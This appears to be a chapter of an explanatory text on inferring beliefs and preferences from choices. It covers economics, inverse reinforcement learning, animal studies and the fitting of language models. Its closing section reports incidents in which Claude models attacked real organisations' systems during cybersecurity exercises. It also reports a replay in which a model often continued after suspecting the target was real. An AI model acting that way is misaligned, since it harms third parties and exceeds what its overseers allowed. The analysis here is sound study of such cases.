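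### Recovering what an agent expects its actions to do

An agent's choices under varied goals can also identify its beliefs about what its actions do, as *General agents contain world models* showed for finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and his co-authors do not require the agent to satisfy axioms like Savage's.

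Their algorithm gives the agent either-or goals and observes which alternative it pursues. Suppose that pulling a lever releases a part 30% of the time, and that the agent must commit to getting either at most k parts in 100 pulls or more than k. An agent that pursues the likelier alternative will switch from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 30, so the observer can infer a probability of about 0.3 that a pull releases a part.

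An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, because near 30 the two alternatives are almost equally likely and a wrong choice costs little. The number of parts typically varies by about 5 from one set of 100 pulls to the next. This variation grows only with the square root of the number of pulls, so longer goals give a more precise estimate. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another, the theorem guarantees that the recovered probability is wrong by at most

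√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3 and n = 101, the bound is 0.065 if the agent is perfect and 0.092 if δ = 0.5. With n = 10,001, even the probabilities of the agent with δ = 0.5 are accurate to within 0.01. For rare events, the bound is larger relative to P. If P = 0.001 and n = 101, the bound for a perfect agent is about 0.0045, more than four times P, so an agent can be very competent without having learned how likely such events are.

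Richens and his co-authors prove that an observer cannot derive any informative bound on the probabilities from an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if the agent is optimal. For longer goals, the agent does not have to be good at every goal of a given length, because the proof that bounds the probabilities uses only n of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* proves that even less general agents contain enough information to compute a model of the environment.

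The theorem assumes that the agent is competent instead of assuming that it is rational, but competence can be hard to check. When the two alternatives are almost equally likely, even a perfect agent fails about half the time. To judge whether an agent that fails this often is competent, the observer must know the best possible success rate, which depends on the probabilities the observer is trying to recover.

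### Beliefs about situations that never arise

Some beliefs affect no choice that the observer will see. Suppose the commuter considers rain implausible and cycles. If the day stays dry, nobody finds out whether, had it rained, the commuter would have expected a short shower and sheltered, or expected rain all day and ridden on.

The observer could offer the commuter a choice of two tickets before the commuter leaves. One pays £10 if there is a shower, and the other pays £10 if it rains all day. Under maximin, the commuter is indifferent between them, because neither pays anything in the only world the commuter considers plausible. The commuter prefers one only if they break ties by considering the next most plausible worlds. Choosing the first ticket would then suggest that the commuter finds a shower more plausible than all-day rain, and would shelter. But this preference only breaks ties,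 so the commuter would choose the second ticket if it also paid a penny in all weathers. Asking the commuter to commit to a plan for rain in advance has the same weakness, because a commuter who dismisses the possibility of rain has no strict reason to plan well for it.

The same difficulty arises with expected utility if the commuter gives rain a probability of zero. If the two tickets are otherwise identical, any positive probability makes the better-placed ticket strictly preferable.

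In games with several moves, a player may avoid a position because of what they believe would happen there, and so never reach it. Marciano Siniscalchi's paper on the revealed-preference foundations of rationality and beliefs in such games appears in the *Proceedings of the 15th Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge* (2015).

### A working order

An observer with a real agent should begin with the questions that no amount of data can answer:

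1. **State the normative assumptions.** Identify at least one outcome that the agent wants or wants to avoid, on grounds other than the choices to be explained, and say how irrational the agent may be. This excludes the reversed model, but leaves the strength of the preferences and most of the beliefs open.
2. **Choose a class of models and check which parts can trade off.** The check should include special cases, such as a negotiator who thinks the other side is indifferent. A proof of identifiability cannot show that the true model belongs to the class.
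3. **Design tasks on which the remaining models disagree.** Change the odds, the chance that the task continues, or the goal. The zero and unit of utility will remain arbitrary, and the agent's expectations about rare events may remain vague.
4. **Ask about situations the agent avoids.** Tickets or advance plans can help if the agent understands them. If it is indifferent, its beliefs about those situations remain unknown.
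5. **Use the general rules last.** Choose the most general belief that still matches, and prefer a simpler model only over others in the same class. The result is a default, which the next choice may overturn.

If several models remain, the observer can still predict any choice on which they all agree. They disagree about whether the commuter caught in the rain will shelter or ride on, so the observer should report both as possible.

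## Fitting people and animals whose choices vary

A commuter may cycle one morning and take the bus on another with the same forecast. The exact matching condition allows this only if the two options are tied. People and animals vary like this so often that an observer who insisted on an exact match would soon ascribe hardly any preferences to the commuter, or find no model that fits.

Some of the variation disappears when the observer describes the local state in more detail, as with the halting robot that used its previous reading. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) analyses mice that chose repeatedly between two options, the better of which changed from time to time. The local state was a record of what the mouse chose in its last few trials and whether each choice was correct. Predictions of held-out choices improved until the record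 covered three trials, then got worse. Each trial has four possible entries, so three trials give 64 local states and four give 256, with fewer observations for each.

When a more detailed description no longer helps, the observer can predict how often the agent takes each action, or measure how far its choices are from being consistent.

### Predicting how often

Suppose someone looking for the can knows that it is at A. Going straight there is worth 19, and going by way of B is worth 15. An exact model predicts the direct route every time. The *softmax* rule, the noisy exponential rule of the earlier sweater example, gives every action some probability:

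P(a) = e^(βu(a)) / Σ_b e^(βu(b)).

The number β is the agent's *sensitivity* to differences in utility. At β = 1, the searcher goes straight to A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%. At β = 0.25, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. At β = 0, the searcher picks at random, and as β grows, the rule approaches exact maximisation. The more utility a mistake loses, the less often the agent makes it. If the detour were worth 18, a searcher with β = 0.25 would take it about 44% of the time instead of 27%.

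To fit the rule, the observer looks for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. If the searcher goes straight to A on 73 occasions out of 100, the odds are 73 to 27, and their logarithm, about 1, equals β times the difference in utility. A difference of 4 with β = 0.25 fits, as does a difference of 8 with β = 0.125. Doubling every utility and halving the sensitivity β never changes a prediction, so the choices can't determine the scale of the utilities. This makes it hard to compare two people. If one takes the direct route 98% of the time and the other takes it less often, the first may mind the extra distance more, or may just be more careful.

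The same holds for a series of choices. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a learner who assumes the wrong sensitivity infers the right rewards multiplied by a constant, if the rescaled rewards stay within the range the learner allows. The framework does not cover agents that never make mistakes. Economists fit similar models, which they call dynamic discrete choice models, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both traditions together.

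Under softmax, no single choice can refute a model, so the observer has to compare the probabilities that different models give to held-out choices, as Ficici and Pfeffer did. Random choice (β = 0) serves as a baseline.

The rule's predictions also depend on how the observer lists the actions. If there are two equally long detours via B and the observer lists them separately rather than as one action, the predicted frequency of the direct route at β = 0.25 falls from 73% to 58%, although nothing about the search has changed.

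### When the model of error is wrong

Softmax is a guess about how agents make mistakes, and a wrong guess can distort the inferred preferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines when this happens for the three standard models of behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning: perfect optimality, softmax applied to the value of each action, and a variant in which the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its behaviour random.

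The variant can represent an agent that allows for its own mistakes. In one example, a traveller can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. Someone likely to miss a connection may sensibly take the direct train. An observer who used plain softmax might conclude that this traveller dislikes changing trains.

Skalse and Abate derive necessary and sufficient conditions for each standard model to be robust to a given error about the agent. The models are robust to some errors, including a wrong sensitivity, and other errors do limited damage. For example, suppose someone picks the better of two prizes 90% of the time, whether the difference is £1 or £100. An observer who assumes softmax choice correctly infers which prize the person prefers in each pair, but infers that the two differences matter equally because the error rates are equal.

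Even a mild error about the discount factor, or about what actions do, can greatly distort the inferred reward. Suppose a mouse chooses equally often between one drop of water now and a larger amount 100 steps later. If its discount factor is 0.99 per step, the later amount must be 1/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 drops. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.95 will infer about 169 drops. For people, the usual assumption of a constant discount factor is doubtful. Skalse and Abate cite extensive behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, with a rate that falls as the delay grows.

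An observer's errors about the effects of actions work in much the same way. Suppose a walker is indifferent between a path with a 1% chance of a fall and a detour that takes 1 unit of effort. The walker must then value a fall at −100. If the observer thinks the chance is 0.1%, they will infer a value of −1,000.

Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues found large errors in rewards inferred with wrong models of behaviour, and smaller errors when the models were more accurate. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests training a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using behaviour collected on tasks where the rewards are already known. This removes the need to specify how people make mistakes, but it relies on people making the same kinds of mistakes in the new task as in the tasks the system was trained on.

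*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends its guarantees to agents that don't follow the assumed rule, if some reward close to the true one would explain their behaviour under that rule. The guarantees don't cover the thirsty mouse, because the reward that explains its choices under the wrong discount factor is about 62 times the true one.

### Measuring the distance from consistency

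An observer can measure how inconsistent the choices are without choosing a model of error. Economists usually do this with an index that Sydney Afriat proposed in 1973 for records of what people buy at different prices.

If a shopper buys one basket when another was cheaper, the shopper must prefer the first, assuming that more is always better, because the money saved could have bought something extra. Take these two days:

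| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | £10 | £8 |
| Day 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | £10 | £8 |

Each day's purchase implies a preference for that day's basket over the other, so no fixed utility function fits both. Afriat's index weakens the test using a number e between 0 and 1. A purchase counts as evidence that the shopper prefers the chosen basket to another only if the other basket cost no more than e times what the shopper paid. The index is the highest e at which no contradiction remains, or the upper limit of such values if there is no highest one. It is 1 for a perfectly consistent shopper and 0.8 here, because each rejected basket cost 80% as much as the one bought.

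Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability*, interpret the shortfall as overspending, so that a shopper who scores 0.8 pays more than necessary for the utility they are aiming for. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, doubts that the shortfall should be interpreted as wasted income, and shows that the person with less stable preferences can score as more rational. The score also depends on the prices people face. Suppose apples cost £1 and loaves £1.10 on the first day, and the prices swap on the second. A shopper who buys ten loaves and no apples the first day, then ten apples and no loaves the second, still scores 0.91.

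A score of 1 does not guarantee consistency. Suppose the shopper in the table spends only £8 on day 2, on 3 apples and 2 loaves. That basket would have cost £7 on day 1, so the shopper prefers the day 1 basket. On day 2 both baskets cost £8, so the shopper likes the day 2 basket at least as much. These preferences contradict each other, but the index is still 1, because any e below 1 removes the evidence from day 2. Murphy and Banerjee reviewed four studies and found that such cases made up most of the violations in three of them. They suggest changes to experimental design that would make these cases rarer.

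Replacing the index wouldn't entirely solve this. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, prove that no index for continuous, increasing utility functions can be both continuous and accurate. In the example, if the shopper had bought slightly less bread on day 2 and spent a penny less, the first basket would have been too expensive, removing the contradiction. An accurate index must give that record a perfect score, however small the saving, so if it is also continuous, it must give the contradictory record a perfect score too.

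Afriat's index requires no assumption about which utilities the shopper has or how the shopper errs. But it makes no predictions and counts a shopper who learned something new between the two days as inconsistent.

### When the agent's information is hidden

Choices may vary because the agent's information varies in ways the observer can't see. The commuter may look at the sky or check a forecast on some mornings and not on others. *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin, 2015) gives a test of whether an agent maximises expected utility when its information is unobserved. The observer needs to know the actual state on each occasion (here, the weather) and how often the agent takes each action in each state.

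Their condition is that the agent could not do better by replacing one action with another every time it takes it. Let μ(s) be the frequency of state s, and P(a | s) the frequency with which the agent takes action a in that state. For every action a that the agent takes and every alternative b,

Σₛ μ(s) P(a | s) [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0.

Economists call this condition *no improving action switches*. Suppose half of all days are dry, and the utilities are the same as before, with 4 for cycling and 2 for the bus on a dry day, and 1 and 3 on a wet one. The commuter cycles on 80% of dry days and 40% of wet ones. Replacing every bicycle ride with the bus would lose 2 on dry cycling days, which are 40% of all days, and gain 2 on wet cycling days, which are 20%, so average utility would change by −0.4. Replacing every bus ride with cycling would also change it by −0.4, so the commuter meets the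 condition. A commuter who cycled on 80% of dry days and 90% of wet ones would not meet it, because replacing every bicycle ride with the bus would raise average utility by 0.1.

The condition is sufficient as well as necessary. If the choices meet it, the observer can suppose that the commuter gets a hint each morning, "cycle" or "bus", and that each hint is as frequent in each kind of weather as the matching choice. The commuter can then do no better than follow the hint. The observer can also infer the commuter's average beliefs from the choices. If the commuter cycles, the average probability of dry weather ascribed is two-thirds, because two-thirds of cycling days are dry. If the commuter takes the bus, it is a quarter, because a quarter of bus days are dry.

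This commuter's choices can be explained without noise. A softmax model in which the commuter always knows the weather would not fit them. Each mistake lowers the payoff by 2, so under that model the two would be equally common, but the commuter takes the bus on 20% of dry days and cycles on 40% of wet ones.

The condition is linear in the utilities, so it is still easy to check when they are unknown. A draft of *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* turns the question of whether suitable utilities exist into a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. The observer must again rule out giving everything the same utility.

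The test assumes that agents understand how their perceptions relate to the results of their actions. A commuter who trusted a useless forecast could fail it even if every choice made sense given that trust. Caplin and Martin report that simple experiments support the model. They also found that how options are laid out can affect choices by providing information, as when the first item in a list is often the best.

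Agents may also choose how much attention to give a problem. Caplin and Mark Dean (2015) added a condition for this case that compares choices across several decision problems. Suppose someone has to say which of two equally likely patterns is on a screen, and is right 80% of the time for a £1 prize but only 70% for a £10 prize. The expected winnings from one attempt at each are 0.8 × £1 + 0.7 × £10 = £7.80. Swapping the two levels of attention would raise this to £8.70 without more total effort, so no cost of attention can explain these choices. Choices whose accuracy rises with the prize would satisfy the condition.

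*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter test for agents whose capacity for attention is fixed. Incentives can change what these agents attend to but not how much they attend. In the pattern task, where there is only one thing to attend to, accuracy should be the same for both prizes. Someone who improved from 70% to 80% as the prize rose would match a model in which attention takes effort, but not one in which capacity is fixed.

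### Beliefs that are wrong on average

*Inverse rational control*, Wu and Schrater's method for estimating goals and beliefs together, allows for an agent that misunderstands its situation. In an interview (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021, *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*), the neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow explained that "rational" here means optimal for the wrong model. If the observer could choose any wrong model, every deterministic system would count as rational. The method therefore fixes the structure of the task and lets only a limited set of numbers vary, such as how quickly food appears and how much effort an action takes.

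*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the method for both behaviour and brain activity. The observer finds the task whose solution best fits what the animal did, and can then work out what an agent in that task would believe at each moment and ascribe those beliefs to the animal.

Wu and Schrater's simulated forager has two feeding boxes. Food appears in a box and vanishes again at random, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint about whether it is there. The forager can walk between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest. It knows all this but has some of the numbers wrong:

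| Chance per time step | Actual | What the forager assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food vanishes from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food vanishes from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

If nobody opens box 1, it contains food 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05) = 75% of the time, but the forager's numbers imply 67%. The forager gets a utility of 1 from food and −0.3 from pressing the button, and it chooses by softmax with a sensitivity of 5.

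Wu and Schrater fitted the model to 5,000 time steps and approximately recovered the assumptions and costs. The fitted forager expected food to appear more often, and vanish less often, than the simulated forager did. That would have made it open the boxes too often, but the fit also gave it a higher cost of pressing the button. A forager simulated with the fitted values behaved much like the original, with similar frequencies for each action and similar waits between button presses. So even with the right kind of model and a long record, an error about preferences can partly offset an error about beliefs, leaving the behaviour almost unchanged.

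The 2020 results also came from simulated agents. Kumar, Wu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Belief dynamics extraction* that when researchers infer internal states by inverting a model of behaviour, the model may not match the animal.

*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) describes the first application to experimental data. Monkeys used a joystick to steer towards a target that appeared briefly on a screen, judging their own movement from the moving scene. The fitted model captured their behaviour and indicated that, when the controls behaved unexpectedly, a monkey changed how much it relied on what it saw. It also indicated that the monkey valued targets straight ahead more than those to the side. This second finding needs some care, given the results with the simulated forager, because a monkey that overestimated the difficulty of turning might also neglect targets to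 the side.

Alefantis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct policy identification via model-based belief update*, studied a monkey foraging at three boxes. They assumed that it had already learned the correct model of the task, and calculated what it should therefore believe at each moment. These beliefs worked roughly like a timer for each box, with a speed that depended on the box's quality. They then looked for changes in how the monkey acted on these beliefs. Their procedure correctly separated two strategies in simulated data. When they first applied it to the real monkey, allowing for three strategies, the results indicated that it changed strategy over time. They derived the beliefs from their assumption about learning, so the monkey's choices are not evidence that it held them.

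### Predicting choices the model has not seen

Recent work on animals relies more on predicting new behaviour. *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards that can switch during a trial or change slowly with experience. Mice hunting crickets alternated between a few objectives, and the rewards of mice learning a labyrinth changed as they learned. In both cases the models predicted actions left out of the fitting and generated long stretches of realistic behaviour. Such predictions matter particularly when a model's rewards can change, because the model could otherwise fit any surprising action by changing the objective.

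Good predictions can also favour one account of belief over another. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* compares models of mice choosing between two options whose chances of reward switched without warning. In some models, the mouse uses Bayes' rule to update a belief about the hidden situation. In standard reinforcement learning, it only adjusts the value of each option after each result. The Bayesian models explained the choices better and matched dopamine release more closely.

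Models without beliefs or preferences can also predict choices very well. *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks* fits networks with one to four units to the choices of individual animals and people, and these networks often outperformed classical cognitive models. The published study covers six reward-learning tasks, three with animals and three with people, including reversal tasks like the one the mice faced. An observer should therefore compare an ascribed model with a small network as well as with chance. If the network predicts better, the ascribed model leaves out some regularity in the choices, even if it describes the rest in more useful terms.

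*Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* simulates two possible aims in a balancing task, keeping errors in position small or keeping errors in velocity small, and identifies them in the movements of both species. With people, researchers can also check whether the method recovers the right aim by telling participants which one to pursue or asking them afterwards, but with monkeys they have only the behaviour.

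### How people ascribe beliefs to one another

Psychologists use much of the same mathematics to study how ordinary people work out what someone else believes or wants. Chris Baker and colleagues' *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017) is a well-known example. In these studies, a good fit is evidence about the person making the judgement rather than about the agent being judged, who may be imaginary.

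In *Capturing mental state reasoning with influence diagrams*, Jern and Kemp asked 15 students to infer what a player could see in a game. In each round, a machine displays two different shapes out of three, and the player tries to add a shape that matches neither. A card hides both shapes, one of them, or none. The students saw records of ten rounds that did not show the card, and after each round they rated how likely each possible card was.

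Jern and Kemp's model applies Bayes' rule and assumes that the player always makes the best choice given what they can see. A player who sees both shapes always avoids them, one who sees a single shape avoids both half the time, and one who sees neither avoids both a third of the time. After the player avoids both shapes once, the probability that they see both is 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 55%. After five times in a row, it is about 97%.

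The model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the students' average ratings. A purely logical model, which only excludes cards that the record contradicts, reached 0.45, because the students gradually became more confident even when no card had been ruled out. A model in which players choose shapes in proportion to their points reached 0.61. Such a player would pick the best shape only half the time, even with both shapes in view. A statistical model that looked for dependencies between the boxes, without assuming any goal, reached 0.86. But after a single round it gave all three cards equal probability, since one round contains no evidence of a dependency.

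The students differed from the best model in one of the three records. The player had seemed to see one of the shapes, but matched it in the eighth round. If the player never errs, this proves that both shapes were hidden, and the model assigned certainty to that conclusion. The students were less sure, and several explained that the player might have made a mistake.

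## Fitting AI systems

A large language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It uses its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its context (the text it is processing). The weights and context together are its local state. Files and web pages are part of the environment until the model reads them into its context.

An experimenter who saves the context can return the same model to the same local state as often as they like. They can change one fact, offer different options, or ask a question and then resume from the saved point, so that the question doesn't affect later choices. A mouse can't be reset this way because it remembers the previous trial. The experimenter can also create situations that would otherwise never arise. We may never observe what the cycling commuter does in the rain, but an experimenter can test a language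 model's choice by adding rain to the situation described in its context.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each token of it is added to the context. The local state can therefore change thousands of times between the question and the choice. Outsiders often cannot see this reasoning. In long tasks, the surrounding software may replace older context with a summary, in which case the model lacks perfect recall.

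The software usually picks each token at random using the computed probabilities, so the same local state can lead to different choices. If the answer is a single letter, an experimenter with access to the probabilities can read them directly instead of asking many times. The temperature, a setting that controls how random the picks are, divides the log-odds between any two tokens. Doubling it therefore halves the sensitivity β in a softmax fit and leaves the order of the utilities unchanged. This no longer holds if the model reasons before answering, because the temperature then also affects the reasoning.

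The wording and order of the options can also affect a model's choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) checks whether a model gives equal probability to two labels for the same alternative. When the alternatives differ, the experimenter can swap their order. Suppose a model picks x over y 90% of the time when x comes first and 40% when x comes second. The log-odds of picking x are 2.20 and −0.41. If coming first adds a constant to an option's log-odds, the difference in utility is half the sum of these values, 0.90. The effect of position is half their difference, 1.30, so position affects the choice more than the difference in utility does.

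### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two states of the world they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented pairs in both orders and fitted a mean utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome, so that

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

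where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This works much like softmax, except that each outcome has its own amount of noise.

Larger models were more consistent. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random answers. Some fitted preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The largest models also chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when they could answer freely, for example about which painting they would save from a fire.

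These were answers to hypothetical questions, whereas in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models, including the newer GPT 5.4, had to start work on whatever they chose. More capable models were again more coherent, although the fit had to remove large position biases in several models. When offered a longer and a shorter version of the same task, models chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the asker.

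Nearly every model most preferred the questions that Wang and colleagues had designed to elicit what models write when they are free to write anything. The researchers call this a preference for leisure. But a language model wrote these questions, while the others came from Quora users. Models in the same study preferred well-written questions, so style may explain part of the result.

A utility that predicts a model's choices may still have little influence on how hard the model works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices by seven models. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred entries written for a high-utility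 outcome to entries written for a low-utility one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The models could write better, since an explicit appeal for effort produced the preferred entry 76.8% of the time. They also responded to some outcomes, since entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor. One remaining possibility is that the models did not act as if they believed extra effort would affect who won. Another is that the fitted utilities describe little more than how models answer comparison questions.

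Other work cautions against treating the fitted numbers as stable values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, and recommends using them only to diagnose a particular trained system. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), which examines judgements that language models make on a person's behalf, notes that even a model that passed its consistency test would have shown consistency only for the items and prompts tested.

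### One belief behind many answers

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) found systematic gaps between the beliefs language models stated and how they behaved when role-playing people in a Trust Game, and suggested that reasoning models might do better. Smolin and Wilder ran a broader test with newer models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who may have kidney disease, players who may be the werewolf in the deception game Werewolf, and social science experiments with unknown results.

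The models answered 16 separate prompts for each case, three asking how likely something was and 13 asking for a decision. Twelve of the decision prompts gave explicit instructions, in sets of three that an expected-utility maximiser would treat identically. For example, one prompt in a set is an instruction to act if the probability p is above 20%. Another offers a bet that gains 4 points if the event occurs and loses 1 if it does not. In the third, a missed case counts four times as much as a false alarm. In all three, acting is best when 4p is greater than 1 − p, or equivalently when p is above 0.2.

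The prompts supply the goals, so the observer mainly has to infer the belief. Smolin and Wilder represented the degree of belief in each case with one number and required that a higher number make acting more likely. For the most capable models, the numbers inferred from some answers predicted the others well, ranking 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. The predictions carried over to areas and types of instruction left out of the fitting. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet, but this effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined closely.

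For the best models, a single reported probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. The reported probabilities set the scale of the inferred beliefs, so if a model exaggerated all its reports in the same way, its decisions would appear to follow the wrong thresholds even if it applied the right ones to its actual beliefs.

The beliefs a model appears to hold can depend on its context as well as its weights. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An observer should therefore ascribe many beliefs to a model in a particular context, and be careful about ascribing them to the model in general.

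### Separating preferences from planning and error

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated preferences and decision errors together in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. Three language models played three games about shared resources with a scripted partner. The fitted utility function weights the player's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the gap between them and an environmental outcome. Other parameters cover noise, discounting, a failure to plan ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action, and occasional random choices.

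An observer who ignores planning could mistake a selfish player for a generous one. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.6 to that player and 0.6 to the partner, so the player loses 0.4 on each token. A selfish player who considers only the current round contributes nothing. But if the partner copies the player's previous move, a token contributed now brings the player another 0.6 in the next round, so a selfish player who plans ahead contributes until the last round. A player who values both payoffs equally contributes in the last round too.

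Abels and colleagues told the language model in its prompt which rule its partner followed, and their fit assumed that it believed this. Otherwise, its beliefs about the partner would have been another possible explanation for each contribution. They found that a model fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. Preferences measured with a separate set of 15 choice tests (ten established, five designed for the study) did not do so consistently.

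Recovering beliefs as well as utilities is harder. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) fits an expected-utility model to language models' choices and shows that adding lotteries with known odds identifies the utilities in principle, though the estimates remain mostly imprecise at realistic sample sizes. The lotteries do not identify the beliefs. Identifying beliefs requires the uncertain choices to vary in the right ways, and they did not in the paper's application to language models.

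### Beliefs read from inside, and measures of goal-directedness

Researchers can also estimate a language model's beliefs without relying on its choices. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b in a text maze, where it had to fetch a key and open a door to reach a goal. They trained probes, classifiers that predict facts such as the agent's position from its internal activations, and treated the probes' probabilities as the agent's beliefs. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the value of each position from the agent's moves.

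They then split the value that a move loses into two parts. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be at P or Q. Going left is worth 4 at P and 0 at Q, and going right is worth 1 at P and 2 at Q. Left averages 2 and right averages 1.5, so an agent that goes right has a *belief-action gap* of 0.5. If the agent knew where it was, it could average 3, which is 1 more than it gets by always going left, so perfect information is worth 1.

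Over 3,194 decisions, reasoning reduced the average belief-action gap from 0.467 to 0.268, while the value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. After reasoning, the agent's moves agreed better with its ascribed beliefs and values, although the probes' estimates of its position were less certain. But the fitted values predicted only 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Part of the gap may therefore come from badly estimated values. The prompt also showed the agent the whole maze, so some of the uncertainty may come from the probes rather than the agent.

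The same experiment contains two measures of goal-directedness, the extent to which pursuing a goal accounts for what an agent does. The first is the share of moves that the best-fitting goal predicted, which was 45.2%. The second is how often the agent favours a move that serves its assigned goal. When Okcu and colleagues interrupted the agent's reasoning and forced a choice, it preferred one of the best available moves 76.7% of the time. An observer with only the first measure could easily underestimate how purposeful the agent was. The second measure depends on skill as well as goal-directedness, because an agent that plans badly will fail at goals it consistently pursues.

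Editing the agent's internals can test whether a decoded belief affects its choices. In the maze, inserting reasoning from another decision redirected the agent's move, but editing its activations had limited effect. But in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), amplifying the representation of a belief that the model had not acted on changed its choice significantly more often than chance.

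### AutoToM

In all these studies, researchers decided in advance which beliefs and preferences the model would contain. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automated this step for questions about what someone in a story or video believes or wants. It uses a language model to extract the events, propose a small set of mental variables, suggest possible values for each, and estimate the probabilities that connect them. It then applies Bayes' rule to find the most probable answer.

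If the answer is too uncertain, the system adds to the model whichever variable, such as a goal or an observation, most improves a score. If that isn't enough, it includes an earlier moment in the story. The score is the negative entropy (uncertainty) of the answer, minus a penalty for each mental variable.

In one example, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The first model includes only the state of the roses, what she observes and what she believes. It gives a probability of 0.5 that she believes the roses are fresh. The entropy is 0.693 and the two mental variables add a penalty of 0.04, so the score is −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693. The system therefore adds her action and her goal. These are evidence that she believes the roses are fresh, since someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely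 to use roses she believed were damaged.

On five benchmarks, AutoToM averaged 80.9% correct, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it used, and 82.7% when people specified the models by hand. Much stronger language models have since replaced GPT-4o, so the size of this advantage may have changed.

Higher confidence improves the score even if the model is wrong. With a third variable, the florist model has a penalty of 0.06, and the system accepts an answer once its probability reaches about 67%. A wrong model can also reach that level, and the score does not include a test of the model's predictions on held-out choices.

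### Did the models believe it was a simulation?

In 2026, a series of security incidents raised the same problem of separating beliefs from preferences. During cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In July, Anthropic described three incidents and said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic added a fourth incident and said it should not have made such a strong claim based only on what the models said they believed.

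A model may continue a task because it gives little weight to the chance that its target is real, or because it cares little about harming a real system. Suppose completing the task is worth 1, harming a real system subtracts c, and the model thinks the target is real with probability p. Continuing is worth 1 − pc, and stopping is worth 0. A model with p = 0.01 and c = 50 values continuing at 0.5, and so does one with p = 0.4 and c = 1.25. Both continue, and their choices differ only if new evidence changes p. The first stops once p exceeds 2%, and the second once p exceeds 80%.

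Anthropic could run this kind of test by returning models to points in the original transcripts and editing what they saw:

| Model | Change to the context | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the target is real | Says it may be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%; still continues in about 45% |
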